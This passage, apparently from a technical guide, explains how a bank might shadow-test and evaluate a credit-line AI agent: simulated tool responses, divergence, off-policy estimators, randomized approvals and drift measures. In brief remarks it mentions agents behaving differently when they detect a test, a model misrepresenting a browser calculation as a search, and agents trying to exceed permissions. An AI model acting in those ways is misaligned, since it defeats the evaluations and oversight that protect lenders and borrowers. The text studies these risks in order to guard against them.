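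Combining methods can make simulated tool responses more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a language model simulate the tool responses. A second model was asked to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. When the simulator had no help, the second model chose the simulated continuation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. With all four, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A response that looks real to a model can still contain the wrong balance, so a lender should also check simulated figures against its records.

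For the credit-line agent, the proxy could return a recorded response when the call is identical to a recorded one, read live data when doing so is harmless, and send writes to test copies of the bank's own systems. It would then have to simulate only the broker and the customers' replies. Each log entry should include the method that produced the response, so that staff can later set aside results that depend on simulated responses.

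### Reads that have effects

A call that only requests information can still have side effects. When a lender checks a sole trader's personal credit file for an application, the bureau usually records the inquiry. Other lenders can see it, and may take several inquiries close together as a sign of financial trouble. If a shadow agent made its own inquiry, the test would add a second one to a real person's file.

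Requests for quotes have a similar problem. A trading agent that asks three dealers to price a large block of bonds reveals that somebody may want to trade. If the shadow agent also asks them, the dealers may infer more demand than there is and move their prices against the live order. Some read operations also use up a paid quota or take an item off a queue.

*FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta replays recorded requests through new versions of its recommendation software and lets some of the resulting calls reach live services. In one case, the replayed requests crashed a shared service by repeatedly triggering a hidden timing bug. In another, a new version sent malformed data to a prediction service and left some of its servers unable to handle users' requests until they restarted. In a subtler case, replays refreshed the usage count of an outdated model and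 so delayed its removal. Replayed requests can also distort the dashboards and alerts that staff rely on.

Where it can, Meta sends these calls to isolated copies. The copies of one ranking service needed less than 1% of the live service's capacity. Over 90 days they crashed more than 200,000 times, many of them from the same few faults, without directly affecting the servers handling users. Some services take too many resources to copy, or their copies go out of date too fast. For those, Meta monitors the shared service and cancels tests that seem to be causing problems. It cancelled about 5% of tests for one service this way.

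A bank should classify each tool by what a call does, including its effects at other companies, rather than by whether the tool's name begins with "get". If the live agent has already pulled a credit file, the proxy can give the candidate agent a copy. If it hasn't, the proxy should simulate a file or mark the case as unresolved.

### When the candidate leaves the live path

Suppose a small bakery asks for a larger credit line. The live agent requests recent invoices, the owner uploads them, and the agent approves the increase. The candidate would have requested a tax return instead, but its request is never sent, so its next input is a set of invoices it didn't ask for. From that point, the live inputs no longer follow from the candidate's choices.

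The candidate often leaves the live agent's path. If a request takes ten steps and the candidate agrees with the live agent 90% of the time at each step, the chance of agreeing at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Of the day's 2,000 requests, about 700 stay on the live path to the end and 1,300 leave it. To keep 90% of requests on the path, the two versions would have to agree about 99% of the time at each step.

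The calculation treats steps as independent, but disagreements probably cluster in difficult cases. If the candidate always agreed on half the requests and agreed 80% of the time at each step on the others, the average would still be 90% and about 55% of requests would stay on the path. But nine in ten of those would come from the half with full agreement, so the bank would learn least about the requests where the two versions disagree.

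The live agent's actions also affect later requests. If it lends a customer $5,000 that the candidate would have refused, next month's account data will show the larger debt. If a shadow trading agent would have sold its shares, they will still be in the account the next morning.

The bank can deal with divergence by resetting the candidate at each step. It gives the candidate the live agent's history, regardless of what the candidate proposed earlier, and asks what it would do next. The bank then compares the two agents only in situations that really occurred. But the candidate never faces the consequences of its own choices, so the test can't show whether it recovers from a mistake or makes it worse.

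The history also contains another agent's reasoning. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) uses a compromise for agents that operate phone apps. The test adds the agent's own reasoning to the history at steps where its action matches the recorded one, and uses the recording at other steps.

Agreement is an imperfect measure. *GUI-Libra* (2026) notes that several actions may be valid at a given step, so a mismatch with the recorded one isn't necessarily a mistake. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent whose measured success rate was 12% against recorded routes and 36% when it could complete the tasks its own way. In a shadow test, the live agent may also be wrong, so staff need to check a sample of agreements as well as disagreements.

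The alternative is to let the candidate continue in a simulation after it diverges. This tests whole tasks, including recovery from mistakes, but the results depend more on the simulator with each further step. For a ten-step request, I expect the bank would learn most by using both methods. It would reset the candidate to the live history for the main comparison and separately continue a sample of the divergent requests in simulation.

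Forking 10% of the 1,300 requests that diverge each day would produce 130 complete runs to examine. Staff should report the results of these runs separately.

### What a shadow test of a learner tests

If the candidate is a learning agent, the bank also has to decide whether the agent keeps learning during the test. Either choice produces a different policy from the one that will eventually run live.

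Freezing the candidate gives a clear result about one version. But once live, the agent will update itself every night, so even a long test of the frozen version applies only to its first day.

The bank could instead let the candidate learn from the live agent's results. The candidate would then see how borrowers behaved after the live agent's decisions, but never after its own. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this using pairs of game-playing programs. One program played, and both learned from its games. Across 57 Atari games, the program that only watched generally did much worse. In a stricter version, both programs started with identical weights and the player stopped learning, so at first the watcher learned from games played just as it would have played them. Its performance still fell rapidly in all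 but the easiest games.

The main reason seems to be that the watcher overestimates actions the player rarely takes and cannot correct the error by trying them itself. A candidate credit agent could make the same mistake. If the live agent almost never approves firms under a year old, the candidate may overrate such firms because a few of them repaid.

An agent that learns from simulated results can learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, saw this on 31 robotics and game tasks, with agents that practised inside a learned model of their environment. Agents that never collected their own data drifted into unfamiliar situations, where the model's predictions were poor and the agents' choices got worse. If simulated borrowers never default after a second increase, a credit agent may learn to give everyone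 a second increase.

In the same experiments, an agent recovered full performance after real interactions amounting to 6% of its original dataset. The agents were networks learning games and robot control by trial and error, so the figure won't carry over to a language model that stores memories of loan cases. The result still suggests that a fairly small amount of an agent's own live experience can correct a lot.

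The frozen test is the most useful for the release decision because it covers a version the bank can release. The bank can run a learning copy alongside the frozen version to look for faults in the update process. If the bank later wants to use the weights or memory that the copy built up, it should test them again as a new candidate.

### How well the predictions hold up

Two studies from 2026 checked simulated tests of tool-using systems against live results. Neither involved an agent that grants credit or trades.

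In the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write the next response. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehavior occurred in these responses and, later, in live use. For the kinds that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, the method correctly predicted whether a misbehavior would become more or less common 92% of the time when its rate changed by at least half between models. The existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right 54% of the time.

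The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. The worst error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the test environment on conversations from its own live use. Differences between the test and live environments explained most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A bank can do a similar check with little extra work by running a copy of the *live* version through the shadow set-up before testing the candidate. If the copy doesn't reproduce the live agent's decisions, apart from ordinary random variation,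 the set-up is at fault.

Real inputs also make it harder for an agent to tell that it is being tested, which gives it less opportunity to behave differently during the test. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of live conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for live ones.

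At Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues compared simulated and live failure scores for four versions of a card-delivery agent. The simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The correlation was 0.74, but with only four versions, unrelated numbers would correlate at least that strongly about a quarter of the time. The simulated customers were also too talkative. They wrote 50 words or fewer in 22% of conversations, while real customers did so in 89%.

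Even so, the simulation helped the team choose what to try. They screened 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations and picked a model that was good at most tasks but bad at looking up information. They improved its instructions and then tested it on real customers. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

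The choice of simulator can also affect the results. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites experiments by Seshadri and colleagues on retail tasks, in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the customer. A bank should therefore use the same simulator for both versions and be wary of small differences in their results.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) argues that a company can skip the live test only if it has a record of many comparable changes showing that improvements in evals went along with improvements in live use. A bank testing its first lending agent has no such record, so it still needs a limited release.

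### Separate environments and limited release

Under Article 7 of the European Commission's RTS 6, a trading firm must test its algorithms in a separate environment used specifically for testing and development. The tests must check that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, complies with the regulation and keeps working in stressed markets without contributing to disorder. The firm may use its own environment or one provided by a trading venue or vendor, but it remains fully responsible for the tests.

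The article defines production broadly, to include market data, order routing, risk controls and the databases that trading depends on. On a plain reading, a shadow agent that queries those live databases is partly in production, even if it can't send an order. Such a test can't replace the Article 7 tests, and the firm should run it only after the agent has passed them. Copying the market data into a separate system probably fits the rule more easily.

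Article 8 requires firms to set trading limits before they release an algorithm. In the regulation's explanatory preamble, the European Commission adds that it expects "cautious limits" and monitoring even for an algorithm that has already worked well on another venue. These rules don't bind lenders, but setting limits before release makes sense for lending too.

*CARE* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a customer-service agent that improves itself. Each new version first goes through a fixed simulation. An inspection then covers every decision it made, since an agent can reach the right outcome through bad decisions. The new version then serves part of the live traffic while the old version serves the rest, so that both face the same conditions.

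The credit-line bank might give the candidate 5% of customers, chosen at random so that it doesn't get only the easy cases. The candidate would then handle about 100 requests a day and, at the approved rate, grant about $300,000 of new credit. A hard cap of $350,000 a day would stop it after 70 approvals, even if it began approving everyone. Learning should stay off at first so that the bank measures the version it tested.

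Limiting the number of requests may not be enough. Nadgowda and colleagues note that a test that sends very little traffic can still disable many servers if each receives one malformed request. Meta therefore confines some tests to a designated group of servers. The bank could similarly limit which systems the candidate can reach. It might first allow access to the ledger, the payment gateway and customer messaging, and keep offers to the loan-sale broker in shadow, because the bank can't take back a loan once the broker has sold it.

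### Leaving shadow mode

A fixed period, such as 30 days, is a poor criterion on its own for ending a shadow test, because a quiet month may not include the cases that matter. In *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026), a program that helps steer the training of another AI system leaves shadow mode only after it has made a minimum number of observations, has seen all nine of its possible actions at least once, and has predicted results clearly better than chance for a sustained period.

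Overall averages can hide a bad result in one group. In *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026), a policy for rationing agents' use of tools stayed within its general limits on past cases, but gave too few tools to 64% of the coding tasks that needed them. A repair reduced this to 1% but lowered the estimated savings from 47% to 35%. The policy also ran in shadow, but its actual savings couldn't be measured from those logs because nobody had carried out its recommendations.

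For the credit-line agent, the bank could set these conditions before the test begins:

- a copy of the live version, run through the same set-up, reproduces the live decisions within normal random variation
- the candidate has handled at least 60,000 requests, with enough from each industry and region to compare them separately
- it has used every tool, and faced a simulated outage of every system, at least 100 times
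- it has made no serious error and no unexplained attempt to exceed its permissions
- staff have examined a random sample of disagreements and would accept the candidate's choice in nearly all of them
- the results still hold without the steps that relied on simulated responses

If the candidate makes no serious errors in 60,000 independent requests, which is a month's work, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1 in 20,000. That still allows for up to nine serious errors over the 180,000 decisions between reviews. Gathering stronger evidence would take months, during which the candidate would become out of date, so the bank has to rely on the limits at release to keep those errors small.

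The candidate can leave shadow mode in stages. If it fails only the condition on simulated responses, and only because the bank had to simulate the broker, it can start deciding credit requests while staff confirm each loan-sale offer.

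## Estimating results the shadow agent never produced

If the live agent refuses a credit increase that the candidate would have granted, a shadow test can't show whether the customer would have repaid it. Statistical methods can estimate these missing results from the live agent's records, but they depend on conditions that many lending systems don't meet. A bank may have to approve a few customers at random to meet them.

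### Missing and late outcomes

Suppose that on one day's 2,000 requests, the live agent and the candidate both approve 1,100, both decline 700, and each approve 100 that the other declines. The bank will eventually see how all 1,200 of the live agent's approvals turn out, including the 100 that the candidate would have declined. It also knows the result of a decline, because credit it never grants neither earns nor loses money. But it will never see results for the 100 increases that only the candidate would have granted, which are the new risks it would take on by switching to the candidate.

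Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision selects which cases get a label, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". Approved customers are a poor guide to the rest because the lender approved them for looking safer. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) had unusually good data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 loans Monedo approved in the normal way, 39% went bad, meaning the customer fell behind for at least three months in a row. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused, and 66% of those loans went bad.

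By that definition, a loan can't default in its first three months, so a 30-day shadow test ends before any of its loans could default. If the bank counts every loan that hasn't yet defaulted as a good one, whichever version lent most recently will look best. It should compare loans of the same age and leave out those too young to judge. A missed first payment is an earlier signal, but the bank needs to use older loans to check how well it predicts default.

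### Weighting the live agent's results

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from the logged decisions and results of another. Suppose the live agent makes some of its choices at random and approves 20% of young firms, while the candidate would approve 60%. Because the candidate would approve three times as many, the bank counts the result of each young firm the live agent approved three times.

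This multiplier is the *importance weight*. For a task with several steps, it is a product over the steps, as Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, set out:

w = [new(a₁) ÷ live(a₁)] × [new(a₂) ÷ live(a₂)] × … × [new(a_H) ÷ live(a_H)]

Here a₁ is the action the live agent took at the first step and H is the number of steps. New(a₁) and live(a₁) are the probabilities that the candidate and the live agent would take that action, given everything that had happened so far. With n logged tasks and a result r for each, the bank can average the results in two ways:

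plain estimate = (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) ÷ n

weighted average = (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The following invented log covers 200 requests, 100 from established firms and 100 from young ones. Each request is a single decision, and profit means profit on the extra credit.

| Firm and live decision | Requests | Live probability | Candidate probability | Weight | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
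| Established, approved | 80 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | $200 |
| Established, declined | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | $0 |
| Young, approved | 24 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | −$100 |
| Young, declined | 76 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $0 |

The live agent made an average of $68 per request. The candidate's weighted profits add up to 80 × 1 × $200 minus 24 × 3 × $100, or $8,800. Dividing by the 200 requests gives a plain estimate of $44. Dividing instead by the sum of the weights, 210, gives a weighted average of about $42. The weighted average has a small bias, but it usually varies less from one log to another.

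If the profits in the table are the true averages, the right answer is $50. Both estimates are too low because the live agent happened to approve 24 young firms instead of the expected 20, and the weighting triples the excess.

The *effective sample size* measures how much information remains after weighting:

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² ÷ (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size for the table is 210² ÷ 335, or about 132, so the 200 requests provide about as much information as 132 that the candidate had decided itself. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) points out that this figure depends only on the weights. A lender can therefore calculate it at the end of a shadow test, months before the outcomes arrive, and see whether the log will be useless.

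A high figure doesn't guarantee a good estimate, though. The table's data on lending to young firms comes from 24 loans of $5,000 each. These loans lost $100 on average, which could mean that one firm lost the bank the full $5,000 and the other 23 each earned it about $113. If that one firm had repaid, the plain estimate would have been $121 instead of $44.

### Correcting a prediction

The bank could instead build a model that predicts the profit from each decision about each firm, then use it to predict the results of the candidate's decisions. This estimate will be steadier than one based on a few heavily weighted loans. But an error in the model will make the estimate wrong, and Jiang and Li note that the size of the resulting error is generally hard to determine from the data.

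The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's predictions and corrects them with the weighted results:

estimate = average of [predicted profit under the candidate + w × (actual profit − predicted profit for the decision taken)]

Suppose a model fitted to other loans predicts $200 for approving an established firm, −$80 for approving a young one and nothing for a decline. The candidate would approve 80% of established firms and 60% of young ones, so the model predicts $160 per established applicant and −$48 per young one, an average of $56. The 24 young firms that the live agent approved did worse than predicted by an average of $20 each. With a weight of 3, that lowers the estimate by 24 × 3 × $20 ÷ 200, or $7.20. The corrected estimate is $48.80, which is closer to the true $50 than the estimate from either the model or the weighting alone.

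The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. If both are wrong, more data may not correct the estimate.

### How long tasks use up the data

The effective sample size is roughly the number of logged tasks divided by the mean squared weight. When steps are independent, their mean squared weights multiply, so small differences between two agents build up quickly. If the live agent chooses one of two actions 60% of the time and the candidate chooses it 75% of the time, the mean squared weight is about 1.09. At 1.1 per step, 2,000 logged tasks shrink as follows:

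| Steps in each task | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1,818 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 771 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 297 |
| 50 | 117 | 17 |

If each task had fifty steps, a day's work by the credit-line agent would count for only as much as 17 requests. Using the weighted average doesn't solve this. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of tasks the weighted average needs can also grow exponentially with the length of the tasks. Jiang and Li describe a version that weights each result only by the steps that came before it. This helps when results arrive during the task, but not with the credit-line agent, because a borrower repays or defaults after the last step.

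Even a short task can leave little usable data if the policies differ enough. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 stroke patients who were treated in two steps, with six possible treatments. Doctors chose some treatments far more often than others, and the effective sample size was 0.21% of the records, or about 94 patients.

Results are even harder to estimate for agents built on language models. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tried to use one agent's logs to rank others on tasks such as online shopping. The weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and on long tasks a single logged task dominated the weighted average. The doubly robust estimator's rankings had an average correlation of −0.15 with the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The plain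 estimate averaged −0.61, so it tended to put the agents in the wrong order. A learned simulator did much better, at 0.82, but most of the rankings compared only five versions of an agent, which differed in how often they acted at random.

A lender can avoid much of the problem by treating a whole request as one decision. It runs the live agent and the candidate many times on the same request, counts the approvals, and computes one weight from the two approval rates instead of multiplying the weights of ten tool calls. This is reasonable if the intermediate steps affect repayment only through the final decision, so it wouldn't work for an agent that also negotiates terms with the customer. The candidate may still need simulated responses where its steps differ from the live agent's.

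### What the log has to contain

To calculate the weights, the bank needs the probability that the live agent gave each action when it took it. The bank should log this probability with the decision, because the next night's update may change it. A language model assigns probabilities to words, not to decisions, and the same approval can be worded in many ways. As Liu and colleagues point out, the company behind a closed model may not reveal even the word probabilities. It is simpler to have the agent recommend an approval probability and a separate program make the random draw and record it.

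The two policies also need *overlap*, which means the live agent must sometimes take every action the candidate might take. Many lending systems are deterministic, always giving the same answer to the same request. A system that declines everyone with a default risk above 4% leaves no record of what happens when it lends to someone at 5%. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) notes that importance weighting can't estimate the value of an action the logging policy never takes.

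The failure is easy to miss because the calculation still produces a number. Suppose the live agent in the earlier example had approved all 100 established firms and declined all 100 young ones. The established firms would get a weight of 0.8 and the young ones a weight of 0.4. The plain estimate would be $80 and the weighted average $133. Both are above the true figure of $50 because they omit the losses on young firms that only the candidate would approve. One warning sign is that the weights average 0.6 instead of about 1.

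Dropping the applicants who lack overlap makes the estimate steadier, but it then covers only the applicants who remain. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that the dropped applicants may be exactly the people the evaluation is meant to cover. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) instead assumes that results change smoothly between similar cases. A lender could assume that applicants at 4.1% behave much like those at 3.9%, and would then get a range of possible results that grows wider as applicants get further from the cutoff.

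Finally, nothing missing from the log should affect both the decision and the result. Suppose a loan officer phones some applicants and overrides the agent's approval when she hears that a big order has fallen through. The approved firms will do better than the declined ones would have, even when their files look identical. A candidate that approves everyone with such a file will look safer than it is. If a program makes the final draw and records the true probability, the bank can weight the results correctly even if it can't see everything that influenced that probability. But the officer's override happens after the draw, so the recorded probability would be wrong.

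When the bank can't rule out hidden causes, it can calculate how much its estimate would change if those causes had a given strength. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) applies this approach to data from a large Australian bank, where different assumptions about hidden causes led to meaningfully different predictions of default.

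### Errors measured on credit data

Monedo's random approvals let Kozodoi and colleagues test how accurately several methods estimated the share of loans that would go bad if a new scorecard chose which applicants to accept. The true share was about 24%. The table gives each method's root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight.

| Method | Error in percentage points |
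|---|---|
| Use accepted loans only | 3.6 |
| Reweight accepted loans | 3.2 |
| Doubly robust, adapted for credit | 11.7 |
| Fill in outcomes for rejected applicants | 1.3 |

Reweighting barely helped, because it can't make up for kinds of applicants the lender never accepted. The best method took default probabilities from an earlier scorecard, used them to draw simulated outcomes for the rejected applicants, and averaged over many draws. This method relies on the earlier scorecard being roughly right about the people it rejected, but in simulations even badly distorted probabilities gave better estimates than ignoring those people.

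Doubly robust estimation was harder here than in the worked example, so its poor result may be less damning than it looks. Kozodoi and colleagues were measuring a scorecard's accuracy, and rejected applicants provide no evidence about that. A bank estimating profit at least knows that a declined application earns nothing. The data also had 2,409 variables per applicant, which made the necessary predictions difficult.

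Hidden causes can distort estimates more. In *JUBILEE*, Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026) simulated a million loans at a time to compare ways of collecting overdue debt, such as text messages and home visits. The simulated lender tended to send visits to borrowers who had trouble paying for reasons missing from the log. Methods based on the log therefore attributed the poor results to the visits, and their estimates of the value of a policy of visiting everyone were about a fifth too low. The doubly robust method's 90% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 2 of 20 runs. When the hidden factors no longer affected who got a visit, the intervals contained it in 18.

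Five of the methods agreed to within a dollar because they reduce to almost the same arithmetic in this setup, but all five were wrong. A bank that runs several estimators and treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy could be misled in the same way.

The simulated lender also chose 8% of its actions at random. Estimates from these decisions alone showed no clear bias, but their confidence intervals were about three times as wide, because each candidate policy matched fewer than 1,500 of the roughly 59,000 random decisions. This imprecision made it hard to identify the best policy. Visiting everyone collected the most cash of the four options. When hidden factors were present, the doubly robust method using the whole log ranked it first in 1 of 40 runs. The two methods using only random decisions ranked it first in 10 and 13 runs, and a blind guess would have been right in about 10.

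### Approving some customers at random

A lender needs to randomize only by approving some applicants it would otherwise decline. It has no reason to turn good customers away at random, because it already sees what happens when it approves someone and knows the result of a decline. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) makes a similar point and describes a policy that always approves applicants who seem likely enough to repay.

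If the bank doesn't know what future candidate agents will do, it needs to give every action some chance of being chosen. But *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) warns that choosing uniformly at random produces many bad decisions and can still give noisy estimates. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes that lenders occasionally approve applicants below the cutoff, but only above a second, lower limit. The lender then controls how far below the cutoff it approves applicants and how often.

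For the credit-line agent, suppose 200 of the day's 800 declines fall just below the cutoff and the bank approves 5% of them at random. That comes to 10 extra loans a day, or 900 loans and $4.5 million of credit over 90 days. If 12% default and lose the full $5,000, while the rest earn $400 each, the experiment costs about $223,000. Once the loans mature, the bank will know the default rate to within about two percentage points. A candidate that approved all 200 requests would lose about $50,000 a day, so its losses would exceed the cost of the experiment within five days.

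*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes a trial of this kind at a South African lender. Loan officers sorted rejected applicants into clearly and marginally unsuitable, and a computer randomly chose some of the marginal ones for the officers to approve. The officers, who had a financial incentive to avoid risk, followed the instruction only 53% of the time. Comparing approved with declined applicants would therefore have brought the officers' judgment back into the results, so Karlan and Zinman compared everyone the computer chose with everyone it didn't.

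The extra loans seem to have been profitable, though much less so than the lender's usual ones. After 6 to 12 months, the applicants the computer had chosen were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry. They also showed more stress and depression. Their credit scores were no worse after 15 to 27 months. These were four-month loans at about 200% interest a year to people with few other ways to borrow, so small businesses asking for a larger credit line may fare differently.

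Even if the average borrower benefits, a random approval can leave someone with a debt they can't repay. Two applicants with identical files also get different answers by luck, and the South African lender didn't tell them that chance was involved. A bank should at least exclude anyone it believes the loan would harm, keep the amounts small and decide in advance how it will treat those who fall behind. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) adds that applicants might respond to random approvals by applying to several banks to improve their odds.

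Refusing to experiment can also be unfair. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration* models a lender that never tests its approval cutoff and finds that the lender can set it too high and approve too few people from minority groups.

### Policies that keep learning

All these estimates assume that the candidate follows a fixed policy, so an estimate for the frozen version that passed the shadow test does not cover how the agent will behave once it resumes learning. A learning agent's policy on day 30 depends on which requests it approved in the first 29 days and the outcomes it observed. For example, if an early loan to a florist goes well, the agent may approve many florists and learn a lot about them, but if the loan goes badly, it may never lend to another florist.

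Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2012), in *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, note that standard weighting and doubly robust methods can't evaluate policies that depend on their own history. Their alternative replays the log to the learner and adds a logged case to its history only some of the time, so the history resembles one the learner would have produced. This uses a lot of data. With results on a scale from 0 to 1, a single replay, however long, can also be off by 0.5 from the average over all the histories the learner might have had. The bank would therefore need many replays on separate parts of the log.

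The method also assumes that the same kinds of customers keep applying and that they respond to decisions as before. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers the case where each new model can change both who applies and whose outcomes the lender sees. For example, a credit agent that loosens its standards for florists may attract florists with weaker credit, who do not appear in any earlier log.

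The bank should therefore tie each estimate to one identified version of the agent. If it releases a frozen copy every month, it can produce a new estimate before each release, using whatever outcomes have matured. With nightly updates, the estimate is out of date before anyone can check it. Prado and colleagues followed each simulated loan for nine months, and in that time the credit-line agent would have updated itself about 270 times.

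## Measuring policy change between reviews

A bank can't wait for loan results each time its agent updates, but it can measure every night how far the agent's decisions have moved from the approved policy. The main complication is that the applicants change too. If the credit-line agent approved 60% of requests at its last review and approves 67% now, the bank needs to know how much of the rise comes from changes in the agent and how much from changes in the applicants.

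### Separating the agent from its customers

Suppose the bank sorts applicants into three risk bands by a rule that never changes.

| Risk band | Share of requests at the review | Share today | Approved policy approves | Live agent approves today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Medium | 40% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| High | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

On today's mix of applicants, the approved policy would approve 0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 20%, or 64%. So 4 points of the rise come from the customers and the other 3 from the agent. In general:

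rise in approval rate = (live agent today − approved policy today) + (approved policy today − approved policy at the review)

The first bracket measures the change in policy and the second the change in customers. To calculate them, the bank has to know what the approved policy would do today. The table assumes that the approved policy's approval rate within each band has stayed the same, which may be wrong if, say, today's medium-risk firms are younger than before. A reference copy avoids that assumption because the bank runs it on today's actual requests.

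Another way to measure the change is to use fixed test cases, which keep the set of customers the same instead. The bank has 10,000 stored applications with the same mix of customers as at the review. The live agent would approve 64% of them, up from 60%, a change of 4 points compared with the 3 points found using the reference copy. The figures differ because the agent has changed only how it treats medium-risk firms, which make up 40% of the stored applications but 30% of today's. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the change in the agent's rule on a constant set of applications, while the second measures the effect on current lending, which is about $300,000 of extra credit a day.

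### Where each comparison fails

Nothing that happens to customers can affect the results on fixed test cases. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses the same property for a related problem. Companies often have one language model score another's work, so a falling score may mean that the work got worse or that the scoring model changed. Li had the scoring model regularly re-score 200 fixed items that people had already labeled, so that only a change in the scoring model could change those scores. When Li gave the scoring model a stricter prompt, the method correctly identified the scoring model as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset. A bank that uses a model to grade its agent's letters to customers needs a check like this.

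Fixed test cases don't show how the agent treats kinds of customers they leave out, so Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on a persistent set of cases and a fresh one. The agent may also learn the fixed cases if the tests leave entries in its memory, so the bank should test a copy of the agent and delete the copy's memory afterwards.

The reference copy covers today's applicants, but it can't reveal a change that affects both versions. If the vendor replaces the model behind both, their decisions may move together and the difference between them may stay near zero. Rerunning the stored applications and comparing the results with the stored decisions would reveal that change. But if a credit bureau starts calculating a field differently, the stored applications will still contain the old values, so the bank also has to monitor its inputs.

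As in any shadow test, the live agent's decisions affect later requests, so the reference copy will decide some requests that might never have arisen under the approved policy.

Finally, a frozen copy becomes outdated. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when deployed agents learn. After three months, the live agent will disagree with the copy in some cases because of things it has rightly learned.

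Running both comparisons helps the bank narrow down the cause:

| Fixed test cases | Live agent against reference copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Any movement in the approval rate comes from customers or data feeds |
| Change | Change | The agent's policy has changed |
| Change | No change | Something both versions share has changed, such as the vendor's model, or the affected kinds of customers no longer apply |
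| No change | Change | The agent has changed how it treats customers missing from the stored set |

### The disagreement rate

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two versions choose different outcomes:

disagreement rate = cases with different outcomes ÷ all cases

Abbas and colleagues define policy change between consecutive versions of a policy. A bank should instead compare each new version with the approved policy, since small nightly changes can add up without any of them looking large.

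Suppose the live agent approves 100 of today's 2,000 requests that the reference copy declines, and declines 40 that the reference copy approves. The disagreement rate is 140 ÷ 2,000, or 7%. The approval rates differ by only 3 percentage points because the 40 extra declines offset 40 of the 100 extra approvals. If the agent disagreed with the reference copy at the same rate on the stored applications, about 930 of those decisions would change, which exceeds the limit of 500 in the example approved range.

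Some disagreement is normal even when nothing has changed, and the bank can measure how much by running two reference copies side by side. If the two copies disagree on 1% of requests, about 20 of the 140 disagreements would be expected even without a change. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same request, even one disagreement shows that something differs.

Comparing decisions on the same requests also removes most of the noise from who happens to apply. The 3-point difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the bank instead compared today's approval rate with the rate on one day before the review, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the result would still combine the effects of changes in customers and changes in policy.

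The disagreement rate covers only the outcomes the bank chooses to record. Abbas and colleagues point out that it misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, two approvals on different terms would count as agreement.

### The population stability index

Credit-risk teams usually monitor change with the population stability index, or PSI. They sort cases into categories and compare each category's share now with its share in a reference period:

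PSI = sum over categories of (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

By convention, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 needs investigation, and a value above 0.25 may require rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to an example in a 1994 book, where they weren't based on sample size or any amount of harm.

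For the credit-line agent, the PSI of the three risk bands is:

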